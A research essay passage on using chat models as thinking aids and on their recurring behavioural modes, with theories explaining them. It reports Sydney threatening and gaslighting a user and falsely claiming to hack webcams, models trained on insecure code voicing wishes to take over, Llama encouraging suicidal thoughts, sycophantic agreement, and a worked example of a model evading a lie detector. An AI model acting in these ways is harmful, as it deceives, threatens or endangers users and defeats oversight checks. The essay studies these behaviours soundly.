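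The operator then states the problem, what the terms mean, what she has already ruled out and what kind of answer she could use. Demski says his brother told Microsoft's Bing chatbot that he was thinking about making a role-playing game, and pressed enter before describing the game he had in mind. The chatbot returned reasonable but generic advice. Demski compares this to a nervous intern who hurries off to write a report at the first hint of a request. The operator can avoid this kind of premature answer by telling the model to ask her questions first.

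Once the problem is clear, the researcher asks the model for several explanations that cannot all be true. For each one, she asks for an observation that it predicts and the others rule out. If there is no such observation, two of the explanations are probably the same idea in different words. Asking for all the explanations in one reply makes repetition less likely, because the model has the earlier ones in context when it writes the next.

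Objections should come from named standpoints, such as a statistician, a security engineer, or someone who thinks the question is confused. Naming a standpoint makes some kinds of text more likely, much as the opening of a document does with a base model. Clearer Thinking's *Boosting Your Productivity With AI* suggests asking a model to identify logical flaws. This is a fair start, but such a general request often produces flaws that almost any argument has. The operator can ask which premise each objection denies and drop any objection that doesn't deny one.

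A researcher can test whether an argument depends on its wording by having the model restate it in different vocabulary. If the argument uses "wants" to describe a model, she can ask for a version that mentions only which outputs training made more probable. A step that no longer follows probably relied on an ambiguity in the word. She should also ask which premises the new version needs that the old one left unstated. New vocabulary can also hide gaps, so she should keep checking the model's claims and have it explain any jargon, as Baez (2026), who has been using Claude to learn mathematics, advises in *AI for mathematical research*.

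The researcher checks the model's claims outside the conversation by opening each source and finding the passage, working through a small case of each formula, and running any code. Asking the model whether it is sure is a poor substitute, because its reply depends on the same context that produced the claim.

In the last step, the researcher starts a new conversation with a short summary she has written herself, containing only the claims that survived the earlier steps. This keeps earlier mistakes and agreements from affecting the next answer. She presents the argument as a stranger's and asks the model for the best case against it.

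### An illustration: fewer flags or fewer lies?

In this invented session, a researcher is reading about a plan to train a model with a lie detector, a program that examines the model's internal activity and flags answers that look deceptive. Training penalises flagged answers, and their share falls from 20 percent to 8 percent. She wants to know whether the model now lies less.

Her own view is that it does, with a probability of 70 percent, because the penalty falls on lies. She saves this in a file and describes the plan to a chat model. She defines a lie as an answer that contradicts what the trained model said before training, when it had nothing to gain. Then she asks for three incompatible framings, and the chat model generates these:

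- The trained model has become more honest.
- It lies as often as before, in ways that the detector misses.
- It now refuses the questions on which it used to lie.

The third framing predicts more refusals. She looks at the training records, finds that refusals have not increased, and discards it.

She then asks for objections from a security engineer, the detector's designer and a statistician. The engineer's objection is that attackers adapt to any filter, which only repeats the second framing, so she drops it. The designer's objection cites a paper showing that such detectors stay accurate. She finds the paper, but its experiments used only models that had never been trained against a detector, so she drops that one too. The statistician's objection comes with a formula for the share of flagged answers, F:

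F = L × s + (1 − L) × f

Here L is the share of answers that are lies, s is the share of lies that the detector flags, and f is the share of honest answers that it flags by mistake. She tries setting L to 20 percent, s to 80 percent and f to 5 percent, which makes F 0.16 + 0.04, or 20 percent, and matches the start of training. She finds two ways to reach 8 percent at the end. Lies could have fallen to 4 percent of answers with the detector working as well as before, or they could still be at 20 percent with the detector catching only one in five of them.

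Next she has the model restate her original argument in the vocabulary of medical screening. In this version, fewer positive tests mean fewer infections only if the test still detects the same share of infections. She had made the same assumption in her original argument without stating it. She also requests a version in the vocabulary of economics, but deletes it because it names Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it, and then spends three paragraphs repeating what she already had.

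In a new conversation, she presents the argument as a stranger's and asks for the best case against it. Most of the reply is familiar, except for one sentence about how false alarms may have changed too. She sets f to 0 in the formula, keeps s at 80 percent, and gets a lie rate of 10 percent. So the 8 percent is also compatible with lies having halved.

She concludes that she can't answer her question from the fall in flags, and lowers her probability to 50 percent. She designs a test with 500 questions. The model has something to gain by lying on each one, and its answers from before training are on record. Someone would count the lies without using the detector. The chat model supplied the formula, the hidden assumption and the point about false alarms. She supplied the question, the definition of a lie, the refusal records, the calculations and the test, and she discarded one framing,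 two objections and one restatement.

### Pantheon

As part of the cyborgism project, Dupuis and Sofia Vanhanen built Pantheon, an experimental interface in which the model prompts the user, the reverse of an ordinary chat. They described it in *Pantheon Interface* (2024). The user types her thoughts one at a time, as in a diary, and characters called daemons add questions and comments alongside. She is supposed to keep each thought short and continue without waiting for the daemons.

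By default, the program picks a daemon at random, though the user can call one by name. The daemon receives the user's earlier thoughts on the current branch, up to the one it will comment on. It never receives any daemon's comments, including its own. This keeps the model's text from directly influencing later comments, but it also means a daemon may repeat itself.

A daemon consists of a general instruction and a list of prompts that the program sends to a chat model in turn. In the default daemons, the first prompt generates a long list of possible comments, and later prompts narrow it down. The user sees only the final choice, but can click on it to read all the steps. Users can write their own daemons, and the creators expected the tool to be much more useful to people who did. A separate button sends a chat model an ordinary request, such as one for a summary, and the daemons don't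 receive this exchange.

Dupuis and Vanhanen had intended base models to play a larger role in Pantheon. They wrote prompts for base-model characters with interesting personalities, but the characters produced nonsense when given the user's text, which looked nothing like the prompt. In the finished version, a base model only predicts the user's next thought. They say that the model has to adapt in Pantheon so that the user can concentrate on her own writing, whereas in Loom the person does most of the adapting.

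The creators report using it for brainstorming, journaling, work logs, personal problems and explaining a subject while learning it. They found it especially useful for getting past an empty page and keeping up momentum. They published no measurements and reported no alignment results from using it.

The most informative feedback came from a user who read the daemons' intermediate steps and found many of the discarded questions better than the final ones. Because the prompts favoured surprising comments, the daemons had discarded obvious follow-up questions that would have helped. One of the creators had noticed the same problem and explained that the preference for surprise was meant to stop daemons from repeating the same canned responses.

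Similar designs have appeared since. The Data Savvy Corner's *Daemon AI Assistants* (2026) describes a hobby project in which AI assistants, acting as a devil's advocate and two editors, comment on a text as the user writes. The project was inspired by the designer Maggie Appleton's sketches.

### From one thinker to a group

Pantheon's creators have since moved on to building a tool for group discussion. Dupuis (NicholasKees on LessWrong) and Vanhanen founded Mosaic Labs, where Vanhanen is chief technology officer, and they are developing a platform called Nexus. According to the creator's description in the Civic Tech Field Guide directory, Nexus is for discussions among about 20 to 50 people. Participants write their beliefs and react to other people's. A language model converts each belief into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the program uses these lists to place similar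 beliefs close together on a map.

Nexus then highlights the most surprising beliefs, which are those that divide people who normally agree or are shared by people who normally disagree. Suppose two researchers agree on nearly every statement about AI risk but disagree about whether developers should publish a certain kind of experiment. Nexus would highlight the statement about publishing, because the disagreement is probably about something specific to it. People supply all the beliefs and judgements, so the model does much less in Nexus than in Pantheon.

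Nexus began as MindMeld. Its code repository dates to September 2024, according to an index entry on Ecosyste.ms (*Nexus*, 2024). A later copy of the project page, *Nexus*, shows seven GitHub stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. Neither page reports a discussion held on the platform, so its usefulness is unknown.

The change of direction resembles the advice in *AI for human reasoning for rationalists* (February 2026), which recommends starting with the reasoning that people and groups do badly, such as noticing relevant facts or finding terms that both sides accept, and only then asking what software might help. It argues that starting with what an AI could do leaves out most of the possible designs. It describes cyborgism as closely related, but says it looks more like a bet on greatly improving a few individuals. The post proposes a programme of work and gives no results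 from using such tools. It also warns that better coordination can help cartels and other groups that outsiders have reason to fear.

### Restatement, agreement and repetition

A chat model can turn a page of rough notes into tidy prose without adding any ideas. *On slop* notes that AI has shortened the time in which a half-formed idea becomes "a clean, confident-looking page". A clean page is normally some evidence that the writer has worked the idea out, but not when a model produced it. Mathematical notation can mislead in the same way. The formula S = g(V, C) looks more exact than the sentence "safety is a function of values and capability", but it rules nothing out until someone specifies g. The operator can test a reply by listing the claims that were not in her notes and could turn out to be false. If there are none, the reply may still improve the presentation, but it hasn't advanced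 the argument.

A model's agreement is harder to dismiss because it often comes with reasons. Willison (2025) quotes Ben Stolovitz, who uses models as "secondary librarians" and says they reliably find sources he misses. But in his experience, ChatGPT "readily agrees with any premise you hand it — and brings citations". Even if the citations are real, they may give a false picture, since people have published evidence for almost every position.

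A model's agreement is weak evidence for a claim if the model endorses false claims almost as often as true ones. Suppose a model endorses 95 percent of the true claims a researcher proposes and 90 percent of the false ones. If she gave a claim even odds beforehand, an endorsement raises its probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent. A rejection lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.10), or about 33 percent, so a rejection is rarer but much more informative. She can roughly estimate the model's actual rates by presenting a claim in one new conversation and its opposite in another. If the model endorses both, she should ignore the verdicts and look only at premises she can check.

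The third problem is that resampling a chat model often gives nearly the same answer again, as with the canned responses in Pantheon. Choosing the best of several answers then gains little. If the quality of the answers has a correlation of ρ, the gain from choosing the best of N is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be for independent answers. At ρ = 0.9, the best of five gains 0.37 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for independent answers. The best of a hundred gains 0.79, which is still less than the best of five independent answers.

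Changing the question usually helps more than asking it again. The operator can remove her preferred framing from the prompt, assign the model a different standpoint, or use a model from another company. She can also generate rough ideas with a base model and have the chat model criticise them. Dupuis and Vanhanen experimented a little with a similar combination, in which a base model wrote part of a daemon's intermediate reasoning, and suggested that it might make the daemon's comments less repetitive.

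## Recognising the modes of a chat model

A mode is a recurring pattern of behaviour that a chat model enters and tends to stay in. A model that gives nearly the same answer however often the operator resamples is in a mode. The text then depends more on the pattern than on the question, so an operator who misses the mode may mistake a stock reply for a considered answer. Researchers have counted how often some modes occur, but the only evidence for others is a handful of transcripts.

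### Modes, odd replies, roles and traits

Many writers call modes attractors, a term from the mathematics of systems that change over time. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble, which ends up there wherever in the bowl it is released, and a small push only delays it. *Mapping LLM attractor states* applies the idea to language models, whose output may settle into stable patterns that resist disturbance up to a point. A disturbance could be an edited sentence or a new subject. Pollak's *All the demons hiding in your AIs* (2026) uses the word more loosely for any recurrent, self-reinforcing behaviour, and acknowledges that the mathematical language doesn't always fit.

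A single odd reply is too little evidence of a mode. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states* (2026), a project from the MATS programme, two instances of the same model talked to each other for 30 turns. In one conversation between two instances of Claude Opus 4.5, one of them wrote that it had been a human facilitator all along. The experimenter had seen this only once. A commenter pointed out that the message opened with a label Claude models associate with the human's turn, and suspected that the model had slipped into continuing the transcript. Even if this had happened once in five runs, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 70 percent.

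A role that the user asked for isn't a mode either, although a mode can show through it. In the same project, one of two instances of Claude had instructions to play a human user, and became an office worker avoiding a spreadsheet. The instructions explain the character, but not why the two instances kept saying goodbye turn after turn, which Claude also did when nobody had assigned a role.

A stable trait is present from the first reply and in most contexts, whereas a mode starts at some point and can end. Claude's frequent use of the word "genuinely" is a trait. According to the LessWrong thread *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), the word appears even when Claude Opus 5 generates text in a user's voice.

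To tell these apart, the operator can go back to just before the odd passage and regenerate several times. If the pattern doesn't return, it was probably an accident. If it does return, she removes any instruction that could have prompted it, then edits a sentence, then changes the subject, and finally asks her question in a new conversation. A pattern that survives the edits but disappears in the new conversation is a mode that the old conversation had entered. If it appears at once in the new conversation, it is either a trait or a mode that the question triggers, and she can find out which by asking the question in a different form.

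Cyborgism has a community wiki, but the names of the best-documented modes come from the reports on each case or from the press and public.

### Near-identical answers

In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which Conjecture published on 8 November 2022, Janus compared the base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?" at temperature 1, text-davinci-002 replied in nearly the same words each time that there was no one answer, and it often assigned tokens a probability above 99 percent. Davinci's answers to the same question varied widely. When asked "are AIs real?", text-davinci-002 used the same template as it had for bugs.

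Random numbers show the difference more clearly. When Janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci's probabilities were fairly even, with a slight preference for 42. The other model strongly preferred 97. With other wordings its favourite was usually 97, 33 or 42, and its probability ranged from about 10 to 70 percent. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* (2023) measures this kind of narrowing as a fall in entropy:

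H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

If all 101 integers are equally likely, the entropy H is log₂(101), or about 6.7 bits. If one integer has a probability of 70 percent and the others share the rest equally, H falls to about 2.9 bits. An operator who can't see the probabilities can ask the same question in twenty new conversations and count the different answers.

Janus also edited the answer about bugs and had the model continue at temperature 0. One edit inserted a remark that some people naively take shadows for substance. The continuation accommodated the remark, then ended with exactly the same sentence as before, which left the matter to the individual. One of several edits finally led to the conclusion that bugs are probably real, although the model's confidence stayed just as high. Janus found no corresponding attractors in the base model, even at low temperatures.

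Question-and-answer formats, instructions, and prompts with a passage the model could plausibly repeat were very likely to trigger the mode. It also appeared in stories about a lawyer representing Google's chatbot LaMDA, though the stories resembled none of those prompts. The narrator kept leaving just as the story was getting started, and branching from a later point led to essentially the same ending.

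Raising the temperature did not help. At 1.4 the text changed little, and at 1.9 it became incoherent. The invented example below shows why. At temperature 1, the stock answer has a 99 percent probability, a sensible alternative has 0.99 percent, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01 percent.

| Temperature | Stock answer | Sensible alternative | All nonsensical tokens together |
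|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 93.6% | 3.5% | 2.9% |
| 1.9 | 41.4% | 3.7% | 54.9% |

The alternative stays below 5 percent at every temperature because there are so many nonsensical tokens that they soon take up most of the probability the stock answer loses.

Changing the kind of document worked better. Janus got much more evenly distributed random numbers by having text-davinci-002 imitate a Python interpreter, though the same code helped much less inside a chat. Prompting with several examples, each clearly different from the last, also helped.

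The evidence for text-davinci-002 is good because Janus read the probabilities directly, although Janus chose the prompts informally. Janus at first blamed RLHF, which turned out to be wrong for this model. The same post includes a more extreme but second-hand example. Paul Christiano told Janus that OpenAI had once accidentally overtrained a model to produce positive text, after which every story it continued ended at a wedding party. At least once, the model broke off the story and started a new one about a wedding. Gwern, in *Generative AI mode collapse*, treats the loss of variety as a general side effect of post-training. Gwern's examples include prose that all sounds alike and refusals to write unrhymed poems.

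### Sydney

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, in February 2023. The press and public soon called its hostile side Sydney, after Microsoft's code name for the chatbot. Will Petillo describes three incidents in his introduction to an interview about simulator theory. In one, the chatbot threatened a user after learning his name and identifying him as someone who tested AI systems for weaknesses. In another, it refused to admit a simple mistake, tried to make the user doubt his own memory, and insisted that it had been a "good Bing". In the third, it claimed to have hacked its developers' webcams. Most of Bing Chat's answers were what one would expect from a helpful assistant.

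An operator would notice that the replies treat her as an opponent, become more insistent when she corrects them, and claim actions the chatbot cannot have taken. The user's identity appears to have triggered one of the incidents, and a dispute over a fact another. Arguing is unlikely to end such an exchange, because every angry message becomes context for the next. Starting a new conversation removes that context. Microsoft responded by limiting the number of turns per conversation, which would help if the hostility builds up gradually.

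This evidence is anecdotal. The three incidents had enough in common to look like a mode rather than separate accidents, but they don't show how often the mode occurred, and they all involve a single product from 2023.

### Spiritual bliss and other ways for conversations to end

In its 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models, a document about their testing, Anthropic reported what it called the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. Its researchers connected two instances of Claude Opus 4 and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively. By turn 30, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity or collective consciousness, commonly with Sanskrit, emoji, or blank space standing for silence.

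This mode is easy to recognise by its vocabulary. In 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5 percent of them and "dance" in 99 percent. One transcript contained 2,725 spiral emoji. The messages in the published examples also get shorter, from paragraphs to short lines and then to almost nothing.

The state is rarer when the model has a particular task or role, but it still occurs. In automated safety tests that assigned one, about 13 percent of interactions reached the state within 50 turns. In one of these interactions, an automated auditor was trying to elicit dangerous behaviour, and the conversation moved from plans for a covert network to short lines about a gateless gate.

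The rate in people's ordinary conversations with Claude is probably far lower. Anthropic also screened 250,000 transcripts from early testing with real users and found 1,787 in which Claude expressed extreme happiness. About 3.9 percent of those were grouped under recursive philosophical exploration of consciousness. That is roughly 70 conversations, or 3 in every 10,000 screened. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the screening looked for expressions of joy in an earlier version of the model, and another Claude model described the groups.

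When the instances could end the conversation, they did so after about 7 turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had not reached the later stages. The state therefore seems to occur only when a conversation continues after both sides have run out of things to say. Anthropic had also seen the state in other Claude models, and the system card cites earlier posts on X, including some from repligate, Janus's account.

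The MATS project tested whether other companies' models behave similarly. It started conversations from five open-ended prompts, and found that several models had their own characteristic course:

| Model | Typical course over 30 turns |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | A big question, then a governance framework, then endless refinement of its procedures |
| Grok | Concrete topics, then mystical and technical wordplay, then about 12 turns of farewell |
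| Claude | The experience of being an AI, then ever grander metaphors, then goodbyes for 30 to 50 percent of the turns |

Claude Opus 4.5 got less stuck than the others. The open models in the OLMo family had no single end state. They covered varied subjects, and sometimes looped through farewells or exchanged empty pleasantries.

The project also tried several ways of keeping GPT-5.2 out of its usual pattern. When it was only asked to talk about climbing, the two instances ended up repeating a single line about how gyms grade their routes. A long system prompt that forbade frameworks, code and structured lists delayed the pattern, but by turn 22 the conversation had turned into a system for making decisions. Only combining the two measures kept the conversation on climbing in all three runs, though the instances still analysed a slipping hand as if diagnosing a machine fault.

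A model can describe a loop it is stuck in and still not leave it. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 talked to Grok, the two invented a colour called "synchroil" and a ritual in its honour. A message from Sonnet then pointed out that they were repeating themselves, and Grok's reply agreed, but they still ended by sending each other the same few symbols. So an operator who asks a model whether it is stuck may get an accurate answer without any change in the text that follows.

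A commenter on the project measured repetition by compressing the transcripts, since repetitive text compresses more. Conversations between two copies of GPT-5.2 shrank by a factor of about 11, and those between copies of Claude by 10 to 12. For conversations between two different models, the factor was only 3 to 4. The comparison is rough, because the files may have differed in length and longer ones tend to compress better. But it is some evidence that two copies of a model reinforce each other's habits.

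The tests ran in February 2026 and included Claude Opus 4.6, which was new at the time. They used five starting prompts, enough to reveal a strong pattern but not to estimate a rate. The models also talked only to each other, whereas an operator takes every second turn. Her conversation is most like the tests when she only agrees or tells the model to go on, because the model then sets the direction. To correct this, she can return to an earlier point and ask for something specific, or end the conversation when the goodbyes begin.

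### Replies to unfinished prompts

On 27 July 2026, users of X began sharing strange replies from the newly released Claude Opus 5. They had sent messages that looked unfinished, such as "see the below" followed by a dash. The model sometimes wrote the missing text itself instead of asking for it, producing a story, a rejection letter, a question from a user, or both sides of a conversation.

The blog Austin's Nerdy Things measured the effect the next day in *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer* (2026). It sent 649 requests through Amazon Bedrock and another 720 directly to Anthropic's API. A message of three hyphens, which Markdown treats as a dividing line, triggered the effect. Two hash signs, which open a heading, triggered it even more strongly. One or two hyphens did not, and neither did the HTML code for a dividing line. A sentence cut off mid-word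 got a normal reply in all 12 attempts, but when the text was cut off in a similar way inside a document header, the model continued the document.

The instructions given with the message made a large difference:

| Setting, with three hyphens as the message | Replies that were documents |
|---|---|
| No system prompt | 7 to 10 of 12 |
| "You are a helpful assistant", reasoning off | 9 of 12 |
| The same prompt, with reasoning on | 1 of 12 |
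| A prompt saying that Claude is chatting with a user | 0 of 24 |

The last result is strong, but it doesn't show that the effect had vanished. If the true rate were 12 percent, all 24 attempts would still come out normal about 5 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 itself ran the tests and drafted the analysis, and GPT-5.6 Sol reviewed it. The blog's author published the programs and raw replies, so others can check the counts.

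The clearest sign is a reply that starts in the middle of a word or sentence, or with a stray colon. Length doesn't help identify the mode, since ten identical messages produced replies of 17 to 4,867 tokens. The speaker may also change partway through. In one case the model wrote as a user telling a story about making mooncakes for a grandmother, broke off mid-sentence, and then answered the story as if someone had sent it.

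These replies resemble a base model's continuations, but they still have Claude's habits. In an early batch of 160, almost 9 percent of the opening lines contained words such as "cartographer" or "cartography". When the message was the unfinished title "The Cartographer of", the first twelve completions all named something absent, such as the vanished or the unwritten. Like the preference for the number 97 in 2022, this is a strong preference that nobody appears to have asked for.

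In *What Claude Saw Below* (2026), Nicholls gives a first-hand account of several hundred such replies. Claude answered his first attempt with an ordinary request for the missing file, and his second with a short biography of his late father. It took much of the material from notes it had saved about him in earlier conversations, and rearranged them into events that never happened. Replies to the same prompt differed greatly when regenerated. In one, the model claimed to be conscious, and in another it called itself an empty room, so an operator who had seen only one of them might have taken it for a confession.

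It is less certain how often the effect occurs outside the blog's tests. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, one user reported it in about 70 percent of attempts, while another failed more than 30 times on Claude's website and then succeeded through the API. A third compared accounts and concluded that some could not produce it at all. Nicholls and others also got it from Claude Opus 4.8. After 2 August, Nicholls could no longer trigger it reliably on Opus 5, perhaps because Anthropic had changed something.

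For a short time, the effect gave people without access to a base model something similar to work with. The thread's author found that prompting techniques from before ChatGPT worked well, and could ask for a kind of document with a phrase such as "see the math proof below", though the resulting proofs were poor.

The mode often weakens within a single reply. Nicholls noticed that many of the most alarming passages ended with a disclaimer, such as a few lines presenting them as part of a novel. A follow-up question usually brings back the assistant, which then firmly attributes the strange text to the user. Starting a new conversation works better, because in the old one the model will continue to treat that text as the user's.

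## Explaining the modes and testing the explanations

An operator who knows why a mode occurs is more likely to predict what will end it. If Claude Opus 5 writes the missing half of a message because the context looks like an ordinary document, then a system prompt that mentions a user should stop it, as it did in 24 of 24 attempts. Three theories offer such explanations. All treat a chat model as a predictor of text that expresses a character, but they differ on how firmly post-training fixes that character. The evidence comes mostly from experiments on training and on models' internal activity, and few people have tested the theories on the modes themselves.

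### Simulators

In simulator theory, which Janus set out in 2022, the model resembles the laws of physics and the characters resemble things that happen under those laws. A prompt fixes only part of a situation, so each sample from a base model implies a different past and present as well as a different future, as Janus explains in *Mysteries of mode collapse*.

On this view, a mode begins when the text so far makes one kind of character much more probable than the others. With Sydney, for example, a few hostile lines suggest a story about a hostile AI, and each angry reply is further evidence for that story. If the hostility returned just as often after someone deleted those lines, that would be evidence against the theory.

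It also makes a stricter prediction about probabilities. A model that learns only by predicting text scores best when its probabilities match the frequencies in that text, so a good simulator of a fair die should give every face about the same probability. Janus tried prompts in which the speaker merely reported the result of a fair die, and text-davinci-002 still gave the highest number a much higher probability than the others.

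Post-training also had a different effect from lowering the temperature. Changing the temperature keeps the tokens in the same order of probability, but text-davinci-002 ranked the numbers in an order that appeared largely unrelated to davinci's. Janus concluded that the model no longer simulated consistent worlds, and that in this mode it resembled a goal-directed agent more than a simulator. The theory therefore describes base models well but needs an explanation of what post-training adds.

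### Reflexes, character and predictor

*A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology* (Kulveit, 2024) offers such an account for models like Claude, whose developers train them to have a particular personality. Jan Kulveit supplied the theory, and a version of Claude Sonnet helped him write it up. He based it on long use of the models and calls it closer to psychology than to neuroscience, and its layers are not the layers of the neural network.

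The surface layer consists of reflexes that certain words or situations trigger, such as a safety disclaimer in reply to an obvious joke. The character layer beneath it is a statistical pattern that makes some behaviour very improbable. Kulveit compares this to Gandalf, who is unlikely to announce near the end of *The Lord of the Rings* that magic is superstition and Gondor should industrialise. The predictor, at the bottom, models everything in the text, including the user, and has no values of its own.

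Deeper layers can override shallower ones. If a user says she feels low, the first reply may be a standard paragraph about seeking help. Once she explains that she wants to discuss the philosophy of meaninglessness, the character takes over and the replies become less formulaic. The predictor can also override the character. When a novel-length prompt shows an assistant answering many harmful requests, the model is likely to answer the next one too.

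The theory implies that rewording a request to avoid the trigger can remove a stock reply, but should leave the character's traits unchanged. If paraphrases produced the same stock reply just as often, there would be little reason to call it a reflex. The template that text-davinci-002 used to answer questions about both bugs and AIs fits the theory, because the two questions have the same form. The stories about LaMDA's lawyer fit less well, because nothing in their prompts resembled the usual triggers.

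Kulveit supports the theory with what he calls retrodictions, facts he already knew that the theory would have predicted. One is that when Claude plays Socrates, the character still sounds like Claude. Such facts are weaker support than successful predictions, because he could shape the theory to fit them. He also warns that theories of this kind tend to be self-fulfilling, since a model that encounters talk of layers will readily produce text that seems to have them. Explaining the theory to the model during a test therefore makes the result unreliable.

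### Persona selection

*The Persona Selection Model*, a post published on 23 February 2026 by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic, focuses more on where the character comes from. On this account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and earlier AI systems. Post-training then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. Knowing the Assistant's traits should be enough to predict most of what the chat model does.

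This gives a rule for what a model will learn from a training example. One considers what sort of character would give this answer to this request, and expects the Assistant to become more like that character. In its strongest form, which the authors think goes somewhat too far, the rule is Bayes' theorem:

P(character | request, answer) ∝ P(answer | request, character) × P(character)

Suppose the model starts with a 99 percent probability that the Assistant is honest and a 1 percent probability that it is malicious. When asked for safe code, an honest assistant inserts a security flaw 0.1 percent of the time, and a malicious one does so 50 percent of the time. One example of flawed code raises the probability of malice to 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83 percent. But if the user had asked for flawed code, and both characters would have supplied it equally often, the probability would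 stay at 1 percent. The model's conclusion therefore depends on the request as much as on the answer. These numbers are invented, and real training moves in much smaller steps.

Experiments have produced this pattern. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then produced text expressing a wish to harm people or take over the world. When other researchers changed the training prompts to ask openly for insecure code, the models did not become broadly malicious, although the code was essentially the same. This is strong evidence for the theory, because a model that only copied its training answers should have behaved much the same both times. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model then answered in German when told to be Pangolin, although its training included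 no examples of this.

Wang and colleagues also found evidence inside GPT-4o, where a pattern of activity becomes stronger after this kind of harmful training. Strengthening or suppressing the pattern changed how badly the model behaved. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text, which suggests that the training drew on a character the model had already learned. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that such evidence could be biased. If patterns left over from the first training are easier to interpret, researchers will find too many of them.

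The post explains the replies to unfinished prompts separately. When Claude Opus 4.5 received only the word "prompt" in curly brackets, it continued a Python program that sends requests to Anthropic's API. Developers use this placeholder in code to mark where the user's message will go. The context therefore looked like a program, and the model stopped expressing the Assistant at all. The Opus 5 replies look like a later case of the same lapse, which would explain why they stop when a system prompt mentions a user.

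Other odd behaviour is harder to explain. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it does, answered that it doesn't, and then corrected itself. Hardly anyone would do this, so it is difficult to see which character the model was expressing. The paper's best guess is that the model tried and failed to combine two beliefs about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it answers "no" to questions that look like tricks. This may be right, but no behaviour could refute the theory if human-like behaviour counts as the character and everything else counts as poor execution. A defender would have to say in advance which kind of behaviour to expect, for example by predicting that failures of execution will become rarer in more capable models.

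The authors are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour the Assistant explains. At one extreme, the underlying model has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. At the other, it has none and works like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. In between, a simple mechanism might choose among several characters. Suppose developers train a model to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to lie, or to switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020. That character would not be lying, but the user would still get a false impression. An operator who notices a sudden gap in a model's knowledge might therefore be seeing a switch to another character.

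### Measuring the distance from the Assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant in the activations of three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Activations are the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes a token. One can treat a layer's activations as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions.

The researchers, with help from Claude Sonnet 4, drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. They wrote five system prompts for each role and asked each model the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role from each model. Another language model judged whether each reply expressed the role. For every role with at least ten suitable replies, they averaged the activations into vectors, keeping full and partial performances separate. This gave between 377 and 463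 vectors for each model.

Next they used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The main direction ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and it was very similar in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. They then located each model's ordinary replies, which they had not used to find this direction. On a scale from 0 to 1 across all the roles, these replies lay 0.03 from one end. On the other leading directions, they lay at least 0.27 from either end. The difference between the Assistant and other characters is therefore the largest difference between characters that these models represent.

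For their later experiments they defined the Assistant Axis more directly:

A = a − r̄

Here a is the average activation in ordinary replies, and r̄ is the average of the vectors for fully performed roles. A new reply with average activation h has position h · A / |A| on the axis. If this value falls, the model is drifting away from the Assistant.

To test whether the axis affects behaviour, Lu and colleagues added a multiple of A to the activations while the model wrote. They prompted the model to play one of 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as a lawyer. Models normally adopt these roles while still identifying as an AI. When steered slightly away from the Assistant, they were more likely to claim to be the character. Steering them further often produced a mystical, theatrical style, though the balance between the two effects varied by model.

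The models also moved along the axis during conversations. Coding and other bounded tasks kept them near the Assistant, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own processes moved them away. Their position on the axis predicted harmful or bizarre replies. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted away from the Assistant until it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Capping the activations to their normal range along the axis prevented this, and the researchers report that capping made harmful replies rarer without reducing the models' abilities.

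These results suggest an explanation for the spiritual bliss state. Two instances of Claude with no task begin to discuss their own nature, which pushes both away from the Assistant and towards a mystical style. Each then reads the other's mystical text and drifts further. If this is right, their position on the axis should start to fall before the Sanskrit and emoji appear, and capping should keep the conversation ordinary. If capping only changed the vocabulary while the messages still shrank to nothing, drift would explain the style but not the loop. The study did not include Claude, so this remains a conjecture. Character differences also account for only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in the models' activations during ordinary chats, so most of the variation between replies lies outside the space in which the researchers found the axis.

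Results from Gemma gave some support to the idea of selection. The researchers fed the chat model's replies through the corresponding base model and found nearly the same main directions. In base models, the axis mostly promotes helpful human types, such as coaches, and inhibits spiritual ones. Post-training does not seem to have created the axis, and the researchers conclude that post-training ties the model only loosely to the Assistant end. This loose tie is a problem for alignment researchers, who have more reason than most users to ask a model about its own workings.

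### Kulveit's objection

Kulveit called the persona selection post a nice summary of what cyborgists had thought roughly two years earlier, and said it was one to two years behind the best current understanding. He also said it did not fit character-trained models well. But he approved of the post for acknowledging that its ideas were not new and crediting Janus, among others.

Another reader answered that the post also cites recent work and reports original results, and compared it to a biology text that has to start from Darwin. Someone who asked what to read was told that catching up mostly requires talking to people in person, which makes the alleged delay hard for an outsider to check. Proponents of simulator theory and persona selection do cite much of the same evidence. LessWrong's *AI Psychology* page lists two posts from March 2026 in which Roger Dearnaley presents emergent misalignment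 (the insecure-code result) as experimental support for simulator theory.

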